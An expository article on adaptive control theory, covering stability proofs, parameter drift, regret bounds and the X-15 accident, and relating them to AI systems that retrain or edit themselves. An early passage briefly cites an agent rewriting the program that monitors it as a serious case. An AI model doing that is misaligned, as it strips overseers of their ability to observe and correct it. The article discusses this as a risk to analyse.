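# Adaptive control and monitoring for learning systems that change themselves

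## Controllers that change their own settings, and why AI raises the question

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers which retune themselves while they run. It developed in the 1950s through work on autopilots. A fast aircraft handles very differently near the ground and at high altitude, so a controller with fixed settings works well in only a small part of that range. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Seventy years of work have produced many theorems about when such retuning is safe, but have also led to accidents, including the 1967 loss of an X-15 research aircraft that flew with an adaptive controller.

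The 1957 definition now fits some AI systems. Most AI models run with fixed settings, but a few keep learning while people use them, and some language models can edit the numbers that determine their own behaviour. Control engineers have long experience with the question this raises, which is what anyone can prove about a system that changes itself. (Control theory is distinct from the research programme called "AI control", which designs safeguards against AI models that may be working against their developers.)

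### Feedback in a heated house

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired temperature, and adjusts the heating to reduce the difference. The heating and the room's temperature therefore affect each other. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard textbook by Åström and Murray, uses the word "feedback" for any arrangement in which two or more systems influence each other in a loop.

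The plant is the system being controlled, here the house and its heater. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into actions on it. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it will do next. For the house, these are the temperatures of the air and the walls, since the walls keep giving off heat after the heater stops. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller did not choose. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people at home as examples for the thermostat.

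A parameter is a number that fixes how a system behaves. Suppose the house loses *L* watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and the controller supplies *K* watts for every degree by which the room falls short of its target. *L* is a parameter of the plant and *K* a parameter of the controller. With a target of 20°C and 0°C outside, the room settles where heat in equals heat out. If *e* is the remaining error, then *Ke* = *L*(20 − *e*), which gives

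*e* = 20*L* / (*K* + *L*).

For *L* = 100 and *K* = 400 the room settles at 16°C, four degrees short. Raising *K* to 1,900 brings it to 19°C.

Raising *K* too far can destabilise the plant. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a correction can become harmful if it is too strong or if sensing or acting is delayed. A heater that responds strongly to a reading several minutes old overheats the room, then stays off too long, and the swings can grow.

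### One fixed setting, or a setting that moves

The installer of a thermostat rarely knows *L*. Robust control therefore uses one fixed controller, with a proof that it does well enough for every plant in a stated range. If *K* stays at 1,900 and *L* lies anywhere between 50 and 300, the formula gives a settled error between 0.5 and 2.7 degrees. With every window open, *L* might be 1,000 and the error nearly seven degrees. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it applies only to the uncertainty that the analyst identified and bounded. Widening the range to include every conceivable plant may produce a controller so cautious that it is sluggish on the real one. *Physical AI* gives the example of a vehicle tuned too conservatively to swerve in time.

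An adaptive controller retunes itself instead. It keeps an estimate of *L*, written *L̂*, supplies the heat that the estimate implies, and adds the usual correction for any remaining error:

heat = *Ke* + *L̂d*, with *L̂* changing at the rate *γed*.

Here *d* is the gap between the target and the outdoor temperature, and *γ* sets the speed of learning. If the room is too cold on a cold day, both *e* and *d* are positive and the estimate rises. When the room reaches its target, *e* is zero and the estimate stops changing. The second formula is an adaptation law, the fixed rule by which an adaptive controller changes its own parameters. Here it changes only the estimate, while the rule itself, *K* and *γ* stay as the designer set them. The house that settled at 16°C now reaches its target, and if somebody opens a window, the estimate rises towards the new value of *L*. The designer didn't have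 to specify a range for *L* beforehand, but did have to assume that heat loss is proportional to the temperature gap, that *L* changes slowly if at all, and that the heater responds quickly enough and is strong enough.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated system that resembles a robot's joint. Halfway through the run, the damping coefficient drops from 10 to 0.1, so the heavily braked joint suddenly swings freely. Without feedback, the joint misses its intended path by a wide margin. An adaptive controller quickly retunes its three gains after the change and keeps the joint on the path. The simulation contains no outside disturbances, which makes adaptation easier.

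### Neural networks, frozen and learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. To train the network, developers start with random weights, feed in examples and score the outputs with a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. They then compute how to change each weight to lower the loss, and move all the weights a small step in that direction: *w* ← *w* − *η*∇loss, where *η* is the step size. After many such steps on a large amount of text, the network becomes a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment.

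One of the first adaptation laws in control engineering, the MIT rule of 1958, is gradient descent on half the squared tracking error. It moves a controller's parameter *θ* at the rate −*ke*∇*e*, where *e* is the tracking error and *k* a constant. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that researchers in pattern recognition were using rules of the same type by the early 1960s, and that Widrow's adaptive filters from those years helped found the study of neural networks. Developers ordinarily train a model before anyone relies on it, but an adaptive controller updates itself while it is acting on the plant, such as an aircraft, so each update alters the data used for the next one and a bad update affects the plant immediately.

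After training a model, developers usually freeze it. *SoftModel* (2026) notes that this fixes both the weights and the structure that connects them, and that the fixed structure limits what any later change of weights could achieve. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give the practical reasons for leaving weights alone. Updating them requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (new training overwrites old abilities) and requires new evaluation and safety checks each time. All three work for a company that builds external memory for AI agents, so they have an interest in making weight updates look burdensome.

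Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, have the opposite aim, to update weights, but reach much the same diagnosis. They hold that the main obstacle to learning after release is loss of certification. Benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact file, and a new file needs new ones. A compressed model rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. They write new facts only into the gap that rounding discards, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file bit for bit. An operator can therefore always return to the tested version. This is useful but weaker than having tested the current version, because the updated model computes a different function and they do not claim that the old test results carry over to it.

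Some developers update their models anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a process that trains its Composer model on users' interactions with it and produces a new version every five hours. A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay frozen. Tablan and his co-authors left the weights of Claude Sonnet 5 unchanged and let the model write lessons into an external memory after each simulated banking conversation. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate across repeated attempts at the same tasks was 39.7%, compared with 24.8% without the memory.

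### Three levels of change

These systems change in different ways, and the difference decides how much of control theory applies.

1. A fixed rule moves the parameters. The adaptive thermostat belongs here, and so does ordinary training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies a pure case: a model receives 20 facts one after another, and the same update rule acts each time on weights that its earlier applications have already altered.
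2. The system's own decision edits the parameters. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters chose and made an edit to itself that raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points.
3. The change reaches the machinery, meaning everything other than parameters that shapes behaviour: the update rule, code, tools, memory, objective and monitors. An agent that writes notes into its own memory is a mild case. An agent that rewrites the program watching over it is a serious one.

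Classical theory covers the first level. Annaswamy and Fradkov write the typical adaptive controller as two functions. One computes the action from the current parameters and the available data, and the other computes how the parameters change. The designer fixes both functions before the system starts, so the plant, controller and adaptation law form a single set of equations whose solutions mathematicians can analyze.

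At the second level, nobody has written down the second function. A language model is a fixed program, so its decisions about its own weights are formally an adaptation law, though a very complicated one. But the proofs depend on particular properties of the law, for instance that its corrections cancel a specific term in an energy-like quantity, and nobody knows how to establish such properties for the reasoning of a network with billions of weights. The third level is harder still, because the change can replace the equation that a proof was about.

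The theorems do not cover every first-level system. The standard analysis, as *Physical AI* describes it, assumes that the unknown parameters are constant and enter the plant's equations linearly, and that the designer has chosen the error signal and the stability objective in advance. Continual training of a language model belongs to the first level because it follows a fixed rule, but it meets almost none of these conditions.

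### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a conclusion that holds if a list of assumptions holds. With the fixed thermostat at *K* = 1,900, the room is guaranteed to settle within 2.8 degrees of the target if the house loses between 50 and 300 watts per degree, it is 0°C outside, and the heater responds promptly and can deliver whatever power the controller requests. The assumption about the heater's power is easy to overlook. The leakiest house in the range needs about 5.2 kilowatts. With a 4-kilowatt heater, that house settles near 13°C, almost seven degrees below the target. The calculation is still correct, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the heater can't deliver the power requested.

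According to Vernade and colleagues, control researchers expect a contribution to include a formal certificate of this sort, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, mostly judge a method by its results on standard benchmarks. Evidence about language models also comes largely from benchmarks. A test score records how one set of weights did on one set of questions, but it does not specify the conditions under which the result would extend to the next set of weights.

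Guarantees also differ in their conclusions. Engineers usually try first to prove bounded behaviour, which means that errors and internal signals never grow without limit. FBSwiki defines stability in this way, as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. The bound can be uncomfortably wide, so a house whose temperature swings forever between 10 and 30 degrees still meets the definition.

Convergence means that a quantity approaches its correct value. In the adaptive thermostat, the room temperature converges on the target, but *L̂* need not converge on the true *L*. On a day when it is 20°C outside, *d* is zero, so the estimate does not change, and the room stays at its target however wrong the estimate is. The error becomes apparent when the weather changes. The mild day lacks persistent excitation, which means inputs varied enough for the data to reveal the true parameters. Many adaptive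 controllers track their targets well without it, as Vernade and colleagues point out, because they learn only as much about the plant as the task requires. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive system has learned its plant's true parameters.

A safe set is the set of states in which the system is required to stay. A guarantee that it stays there applies at every moment, including on the way to the goal. Convergence does not provide this guarantee, because a stable robot can reach its destination by a path that runs through an obstacle. Staying in the safe set does not guarantee convergence either, since a robot that never moves may be safe but will never arrive.

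Timely detection is a guarantee about a monitor, a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes. The guarantee has to specify both the delay between a change and the alarm and the rate of false alarms. Either number alone isn't enough. For example, a monitor that sounds continuously has no delay, but its alarm doesn't show whether anything has changed.

The remaining kind bounds the probability of accepting a bad change. It applies to a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect, and it has to cover every decision the gate will make. At Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, a gate would evaluate about 1,750 candidates a year. Keeping the chance of even one wrong acceptance in that year below 5%, with the 5% divided equally among the decisions, would limit the risk per decision to about 0.003%.

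## Stability: what adaptive control proves

For systems in which a fixed law changes the parameters, control engineers have proved that, under stated conditions, an adaptive controller keeps every signal bounded and brings the plant to the behaviour its designer specified. This holds even if the plant's parameters were unknown beforehand. The proof takes only a few lines for the simplest plant, which also illustrates how much the result does not settle.

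### A model to imitate

The best-known design is model reference adaptive control. The designer writes a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. For an aircraft, this might be a set of equations in which the nose reaches any commanded angle within two seconds without overshooting. A computer runs the model alongside the plant and gives both the same command. The tracking error is the difference between the plant's state and the model's. The controller multiplies its measurements by adjustable factors, called gains, to produce an action. The adaptation law uses the tracking error to change the gains.

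For this to work, some fixed setting of the gains must make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. Engineers call this the matching condition. Vernade and colleagues compare it to the assumption in reinforcement learning that the learner can represent the best policy. The designer has to know that a matching setting exists, but not its value.

Åström and Wittenmark introduced the self-tuning regulator in 1973. In its basic form, it estimates the plant's parameters from incoming data and computes the controller that would be best if the estimates were correct, a shortcut known as certainty equivalence. It has no reference model and usually aims to keep a noisy output, such as the thickness of paper leaving a mill, as steady as possible. The workshop paper *Self tuning regulators* (1975) describes the construction of these algorithms as partly heuristic. At that time, it was an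 empirical finding that in several cases they converged to the controller an engineer would have designed with full knowledge of the plant.

### From the MIT rule to Lyapunov's method

Model reference control also began without a proof, using the gradient descent of the MIT rule. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, list an MIT model reference system on the F-101A fighter among the adaptive controllers in flight tests that began in 1961. The rule's derivation treats the gain as constant when computing the gradient, but the gain changes while the plant is still responding to it. If it changes quickly, each correction is based on the effect of a gain that the controller no longer uses. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the rule can become unstable with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference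 adaptive control systems*, noted that even quite simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs.

Parks's remedy was to start from the stability proof. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov had shown how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations, by finding a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. For a ball released in a bowl with friction, energy is such a quantity, so the ball can't climb higher than it started. Parks chose the energy-like quantity first and then picked an adaptation law that would keep it from increasing.

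Lindorff and Carroll, in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, also name Rang, and Shackcloth and Butchart, among the first to obtain guaranteed global stability this way. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), full stability proofs for self-tuning controllers and for model reference controllers that update in discrete steps came only at the end of the 1970s, and even those assumed ideal conditions. By then, adaptive controllers had been used in flight for more than fifteen years.

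### The proof for one unknown number

Take a chemical reactor that heats itself. Let *x* be its temperature above the normal operating point and *u* the heating or, if negative, the cooling that the controller applies. The plant is

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,

where the prime means rate of change and *a* is unknown. If *a* is positive, any deviation grows by itself. The controller is *u* = −*kx* + *r*, with an adjustable gain *k* and a command *r*. The reference model is *x*ₘ′ = −2*x*ₘ + *r*, which returns smoothly to zero when the command is zero. With the controller in place the plant obeys *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *r*, so it matches the model exactly when *k* = *a* + 2. Nobody can set that gain directly, because nobody knows *a*.

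Let *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ be the tracking error. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

*e*′ = −2*e* − (*k* − *a* − 2)*x*.

The first term shrinks the error. The second comes from the wrong gain and can push the error either way. Now let the gain change by the law *k*′ = *gex*, where *g* is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning, and consider

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *a* − 2)²/(2*g*).

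This adds the tracking error and the gain error, both squared. Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *ee*′ + (*k* − *a* − 2)*k*′/*g* = −2*e*² − (*k* − *a* − 2)*xe* + (*k* − *a* − 2)*ex* = −2*e*².

This law makes the two terms containing the unknown *a* cancel, which is the reason for choosing it. The controller doesn't need to know *a* to run the law, only *e* and *x*, which it can measure.

Several conclusions follow, for any starting values and any bounded command:

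- Since *V* never increases, the tracking error and the gain stay bounded. The reference model's state is bounded too, and therefore so are *x* and *u*.
- The total squared error over all time, ∫*e*² d*t*, is at most *V*(0)/2.
- The tracking error goes to zero. Its rate of change is bounded, so it can't keep producing spikes without making that total infinite.
- The gain settles at some constant value, because *V* has a limit and *e* no longer contributes to it. The proof does not make that constant equal to *a* + 2.

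With many states and gains, the calculation uses matrices, but the terms cancel in the same way. Annaswamy and Fradkov also point out that the resulting law is still gradient descent, on a loss that includes the rate at which the squared error changes. The MIT rule's loss leaves out that rate and therefore the plant's dynamics.

Digital controllers update in steps, and steps that are too large can cause instability. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) analyzes a simpler problem, in which an algorithm uses gradient descent with step size *η* to predict a number from a list of measured features *x*. If a perfect setting of the parameters exists, each step changes the squared parameter error by −*ηe*²(2 − *η*|*x*|²), where *e* is the prediction error. The parameter error can grow if *η*|*x*|² exceeds 2, so a step size that is safe for small signals may be too large for big ones. The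 standard fix is to divide the step size by a quantity that grows with |*x*|².

### A run that satisfies the theorem

Suppose *a* = 3, *g* = 1, the command is zero, the reactor starts one degree too warm and the gain starts at zero. The reference model starts at zero and stays there, so *e* = *x* and the equations become *x*′ = (3 − *k*)*x* and *k*′ = *x*². The quantity *x*² + (*k* − 3)² is constant because its two terms change at equal and opposite rates. It starts at 1 + 9 = 10, so the temperature and the gain move along a circle of radius √10, about 3.16.

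| Time | Temperature *x* | Gain *k* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 13.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.56 | 11.9 |
| 0.575 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 5.76 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 6.16 | 0.7 |

The temperature error more than triples before it falls. *V* decreases the whole time, because the gain error shrinks faster than the temperature error grows. A vessel that bursts at three degrees above normal would burst during this run, even though the proof is correct.

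Stability therefore doesn't keep the transient within a limit the designer chose. An engineer can deduce from *V* alone that *x* stays below √26, about 5.1, but only by using the value of *a*. If the gain starts below *a*, the peak is √(*x*(0)² + (*a* − *k*(0))²/*g*). With *a* = 30 instead of 3, the temperature would reach 30 degrees. Faster learning lowers the peak. With *a* = 3 and *g* = 100, it is only 1.04, but the gain ends at 13.4, and strong feedback is dangerous in a real plant with delays. Keeping the state within a limit requires an additional mechanism, such as a filter that overrides unsafe actions.

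The gain also settles at the wrong value, 3 + √10 (about 6.16) instead of the matching gain of 5. As with the thermostat on a mild day, nobody could tell this from the temperature. If the operator now sets the command to 2, the reference model rises to 1, but the plant, with a gain of 6.16, heads for only 0.63. The error reappears and adaptation starts again. An engineer who had inferred *a* from the settled gain would have got 4.16.

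### When the data reveal the parameters

That new command also corrects the gain. With *r* held at 2, the reference model's temperature stays at 1, so the reactor's temperature must approach 1 too. If the gain stayed wrong by a nonzero amount *c*, the error equation would reduce to *e*′ ≈ −*c*, and the error would move away from zero. The proof rules this out, so the gain must approach 5.

Persistent excitation makes this precise. Let *φ* be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in the reactor is just *x*. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length *T* and a positive number *α* such that, for every starting time *t*,

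∫ *φφ*ᵀ dτ ≥ *αI*, integrating from *t* to *t* + *T*.

Here *φφ*ᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the signals, and *I* is the identity matrix. The inequality means that every window of length *T* contains at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the parameters. In the run above, the integral of *x*² over all time is only 6.16, which equals the total change in the gain. Later windows contain almost no information, so the condition fails.

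With several unknowns, the signals also have to vary in different ways. Suppose the effect of the cooling is unknown too, so the controller must learn one gain for *x* and another for *r*. Under a constant command, *x* and *r* both settle at fixed values, so many pairs of gains give the same action. A sine-wave command makes *x* lag behind *r*, and then only one pair of gains fits the data. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge. They also caution that it depends on signals inside the feedback loop, so a designer can't assume it will hold.

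Excitation conflicts with regulation, since deliberately varying the reactor's temperature to learn about the reactor means not holding it steady. In 1960 Feldbaum called the problem of balancing the two "dual control", and researchers in reinforcement learning know it as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Classical adaptive control mostly avoids the trade-off, because tracking doesn't require the true parameters.

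### What the classical proofs assume

The reactor example is easy because the controller measures the whole state and the effect of its action on the plant is known. Usually a controller measures only some outputs. The classical proofs for this case assume four facts about a linear plant with constant parameters.

The designer must know the sign of the gain from input to output, which is whether more input pushes the output up or down. Suppose a technician has cross-wired the reactor's actuator, so that *x*′ = 3*x* − *u*, and the adaptation law stays the same. The feedback now adds heat when the reactor is hot, and the law then raises the feedback gain, which adds more heat. From the same starting values, the temperature in the equations becomes infinite at time 0.62. Morse conjectured that no controller could stabilise such a plant without knowing the sign. Nussbaum disproved this in 1983,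 according to a timeline in the University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* lecture notes. His controller tries gains of both signs and of growing size until one works, which is hardly acceptable in a reactor. Annaswamy and Fradkov list lack of robustness, a need for persistent excitation and heavy computation among the drawbacks of relaxing the classical assumptions.

The designer also needs to know the plant's order (its number of state variables), or at least an upper limit on it, because the order determines how many gains the controller adjusts. This requirement excludes plants with vibrations, sensor lags or delays that the designer left out of the model, and nearly every real plant has some. Small disturbances can also make the gains drift.

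The relative degree is the number of integrations between input and output. The reactor's is one, since cooling directly affects the rate of temperature change. A cart pushed to a position has relative degree two, because force changes velocity, which changes position. The simple adaptation law works for a relative degree of one, but higher values need a more elaborate law. A slow valve between the controller and the reactor would raise the relative degree, so the assumption excludes a plant that may or may not have one.

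Finally, the plant must be minimum phase. To make the output follow a command exactly, a controller must in effect compute the input that would produce that output. If the plant is not minimum phase, this input can grow without limit even while the output follows the command perfectly. Aircraft altitude is a common example. To raise the nose, the elevator pushes the tail down, so the aircraft sinks slightly before it climbs. An adaptive controller designed to track altitude exactly would demand ever larger elevator movements.

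### Regret

Learning theorists study the same plants but ask how much performance a controller loses by having to learn the plant. They usually study the linear quadratic problem, in which the state changes linearly under random noise and each step adds a quadratic cost, such as *x*² + *u*². Regret after *T* steps is the total cost minus the cost of the best controller that knows the plant.

A stability proof doesn't control this quantity. Suppose the reactor with *a* = 3 is subject to random noise of unit strength, and the penalty per unit of time is *x*² + *u*². A fixed gain of 5 then gives an average penalty of 6.5, while the best gain, 3 + √10, gives 6.16. The earlier run ended at the best gain only by coincidence; if it had started two degrees too warm, it would have ended at a gain of 6.61. The designer chose a reference model that doesn't minimize the penalty, so a controller that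 had learned to imitate it perfectly would keep a gain of 5 and exceed the minimum by 0.34 per unit of time indefinitely.

A regret bound guarantees that the average excess cost per step shrinks, and at what rate. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) reviews the results. In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved that a computationally demanding method can keep regret from growing faster than √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. By 2019 Mania and colleagues had proved the same rate for simple certainty equivalence with a fading exploration signal, and a year later Simchowitz and Foster showed that no method can do better in general. At this rate the average excess cost per step falls like 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The stability proof for the reactor gives no such rate. It bounds the total squared error, but that error measures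 distance from the reference model instead of cost, and the bound's value depends on the unknown *a*.

A regret bound, in turn, limits only the total regret over all steps. If the constant in front of √*T* is 1, a bound over a million steps permits a single step to add 1,000 to the regret, which means a state of about 32 where 1 might be normal. Fisher and Annaswamy note that the 2011 approach can produce very large states in practice. Many of the later methods also need an initial controller that already stabilises the plant, or very accurate initial estimates. The reactor's adaptive controller needed neither, as it began with a gain of zero on an unstable plant.

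The two traditions also differ in whether learning slows over time. Gibson and Acharya show that methods with optimal regret must learn more and more slowly by reducing either their step size or their exploration, typically in proportion to 1/√*t*. In classical adaptive control, the step size depends on the size of the signals and doesn't shrink with time. If the plant changes after a million steps, a learner whose step size has fallen to a thousandth of its original value will respond very slowly. The usual regret bound doesn't reflect this problem because it applies only to a plant that never changes.

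Even when the plant is fixed, the lowest achievable regret depends on what can be learned from the data. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, considers controllers that receive only noisy outputs and are given a family of models that includes the plant. Liu proves that the lowest achievable worst-case regret either stays bounded or grows like log *T*, a fractional power of *T*, or *T* itself. The rate depends on how quickly the evidence distinguishing two models shrinks as their optimal controllers become more alike. Regret stays bounded if every model in the family has the same optimal controller. It can grow in proportion to *T* if the plant has a hidden state that adds to the cost but never affects any measurement. In Liu's example, an unknown number *θ* determines how the visible state drives the hidden one. The best action depends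 on *θ*, but *θ* can't be estimated from the data, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to *T* under every policy, even though the plant is stable without any control. Liu also shows that when the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, this case can't occur and the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows no faster than √*T*.

### Putting the two together

Fisher and Annaswamy combine both kinds of guarantee in one controller. A fast inner loop does model reference adaptation at every step. A slower outer loop estimates the plant, computes the optimal gain for that estimate, and replaces the reference model with one that behaves as the estimated plant would under that gain. The controller also adds a small sum of sine waves to its actions to provide excitation, and reduces it as the estimates improve. They use sine waves because random noise contains high frequencies that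 could set off unmodelled vibrations.

They prove that regret grows no faster than √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that the designer can set close to one. Stability does not depend on exploration, so an operator can switch exploration off at any moment and lose only the guarantee of optimal cost. In simulations of a slightly unstable plant, the method did as well as standard certainty equivalence when both started with a stabilising controller. When the initial controller was unstable, the older methods ran up large costs before they recovered, while the new one stabilised the plant quickly. The method still needs the classical assumptions in another form. The controller must measure the full state, the designer must supply a stable reference model that some setting of the gains can match, and the unknown parameters must lie in a known range, which in the common case fixes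 the signs of the input gains. Because the noise is random, the stability result limits the probability of large states but does not rule them out.

Reinforcement learning with neural networks usually has neither guarantee. Vernade and colleagues explain that common methods search for a good final policy without regard to performance during learning, and that their learning rules can diverge when a neural network estimates the long-run value of actions. They tried adding classical adaptation beneath such a policy on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They trained the policy, froze it, and then halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might. The frozen policy's performance dropped sharply. With an adaptive controller at each joint, the joints behaved as they had before the change and the robot ran well again. For this to work, they had to make the adaptation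 very slow, clamp a gain between −0.3 and 0.3, and replace the tracking error, which the robot's contacts with the ground had made useless, with a one-step prediction error. They acknowledge that this last change gives up the guarantees that hold for linear plants.

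## Robustness: how proven adaptation fails and how it is repaired

The reactor proof assumes that the plant's equation is exact and that nothing outside the plant disturbs the temperature. No real plant meets either condition, and even a very small violation can make an adaptive controller lose control completely. Control engineers worked this out in the early 1980s, after an adaptive controller had contributed to a death.

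### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft launched from a B-52 bomber. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to have any effect, so small rockets had to turn the aircraft instead. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which was designed without a Lyapunov proof. It compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small.

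The adaptive controller flew 65 times, and pilots rated it well above the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft for flight outside the atmosphere and re-entry. But it used the size of the oscillation to detect excessive gain, and this was often misleading. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide an excessive gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could look like oscillation and push the gain down. On two flights, a large pilot command saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past the critical value. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch briefly used all their available movement, leaving the pilot without roll control.

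On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft with a new experiment in its wingtip pod. According to NASA (2015), the experiment's commercial motor had worked without trouble at lower altitudes, but it had a high-voltage component that arced in thin air. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The arcing began one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights and lost dampers, while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. His main attitude instrument was in a rarely used mode, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the normal one. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin near Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin after 29 seconds, but the aircraft was then in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive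 controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault set off the accident and that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They judge that the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle by switching the adaptive controller off, as the procedure required. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* gives the common verdict that the crash was "due to adaptive control", but the reconstruction supports only the narrower claim that adaptation ended the chance of recovery after the loss of control had begun. Engineers already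 knew that the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain and had regarded this as harmless. According to NASA, describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method for predicting such oscillations, accounts for this one, and designers relying on simulation alone might have missed it.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give the limits of adaptation a larger role in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modeling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its course and entered a spin, much as the real one did. A newer adaptive controller, with a stability proof that allows for saturated actuators, completed the same flight. They infer that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern controller. The simulation can't support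 that claim, because they chose the 80% failure themselves and their model did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. It does show that adjusting a single gain in each axis may be too little when damage makes the aircraft lopsided.

### A drift that looks like success

Having a proof doesn't remove the danger. Take the reactor from the stability proof, with its unstable coefficient of 3 and a zero command, and add a small constant source of heat:

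*x*′ = 3*x* − *kx* + 1, with *k*′ = *x*².

The gain can now never settle. As long as the extra heat holds the temperature slightly above normal, *x*² is positive and the gain goes up. Once *k* is large, the temperature sits near the value at which heating and cooling balance, *x* ≈ 1/(*k* − 3). Substituting this into the gain law gives *k*′ ≈ 1/(*k* − 3)², and therefore

(*k* − 3)³ ≈ 3*t*.

The gain grows roughly as the cube root of time, which is slow but has no limit.

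With the disturbance included, the energy-like quantity from the proof changes at a rate of −2*x*² + *x* instead of −2*x*². This rate is negative when the temperature error *x* is above one half, so large errors still shrink. It is positive for errors between zero and one half, so the gain error can keep growing while the temperature error stays small.

On paper the growing gain does no harm, because this plant tolerates any gain above 3. A real cooling system has lags. Suppose the control signal passes through two of them, each with a time constant of 0.05, perhaps a valve and a pipe. For a fixed gain, the loop then obeys

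0.0025*s*³ + 0.0925*s*² + 0.7*s* + (*k* − 3) = 0,

where each solution *s* gives the growth rate of one mode of the system. The standard test for a cubic says that all modes die away if *k* is above 3 and 0.0025(*k* − 3) is less than 0.0925 × 0.7, which means *k* below 28.9. The drifting gain gets there when 3*t* = 25.9³, at a time of about 5,800.

Until then an operator would only see the temperature error shrink, from about 0.14 at time 100 to 0.07 at time 1,000 and 0.04 just before the limit. Then the temperature begins to swing, with a period of about 0.4. The swings increase *x*², which pushes the gain up faster. The reactor doesn't recover, because this law can't lower the gain.

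### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that this was a general weakness of the algorithms with proofs. Their designer believes that the plant is 2/(*s* + 1), shorthand for *y*′ = −*y* + 2*u*, and wants it to behave like the reference model 3/(*s* + 3). In fact the control signal also passes through a fast component,

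229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229),

whose own transients die out about fifteen times faster than the plant's. Most engineers would leave it out of the model. The controller adjusts one gain on the measured output and another on the command. If the simple model were right, a feedback gain of 1 would match the reference model exactly. With the fast component included, any fixed feedback gain up to about 17 still gives a stable loop, so a non-adaptive engineer would have an enormous margin.

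The first destabilising input is a command, 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t*. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the plant responds half a cycle late, so corrections add to the error instead of cancelling it. The adaptation law responds to the persistent error by changing the gains further, which makes the oscillation bigger until the loop goes unstable. No instability appeared when the command oscillated at 8 radians per second, where the delay is shorter.

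The second input is a disturbance, a small oscillation of 0.5 sin 8*t* added to the measured output while the command stays at 2. The output appears to settle into a steady ripple, while the feedback gain drifts until the loop becomes unstable. The adaptation law multiplies the tracking error by the measured output, and the ripple appears in both. Their product therefore contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative, so on average it pushes the gain in one direction. The reactor's gain drifted in the same way. The squared term also explains why, as Rohrs and colleagues report, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance quadruples the time, but no persistent disturbance is small enough to be safe. Even a constant disturbance with a command of zero eventually destabilised their simulated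 plant.

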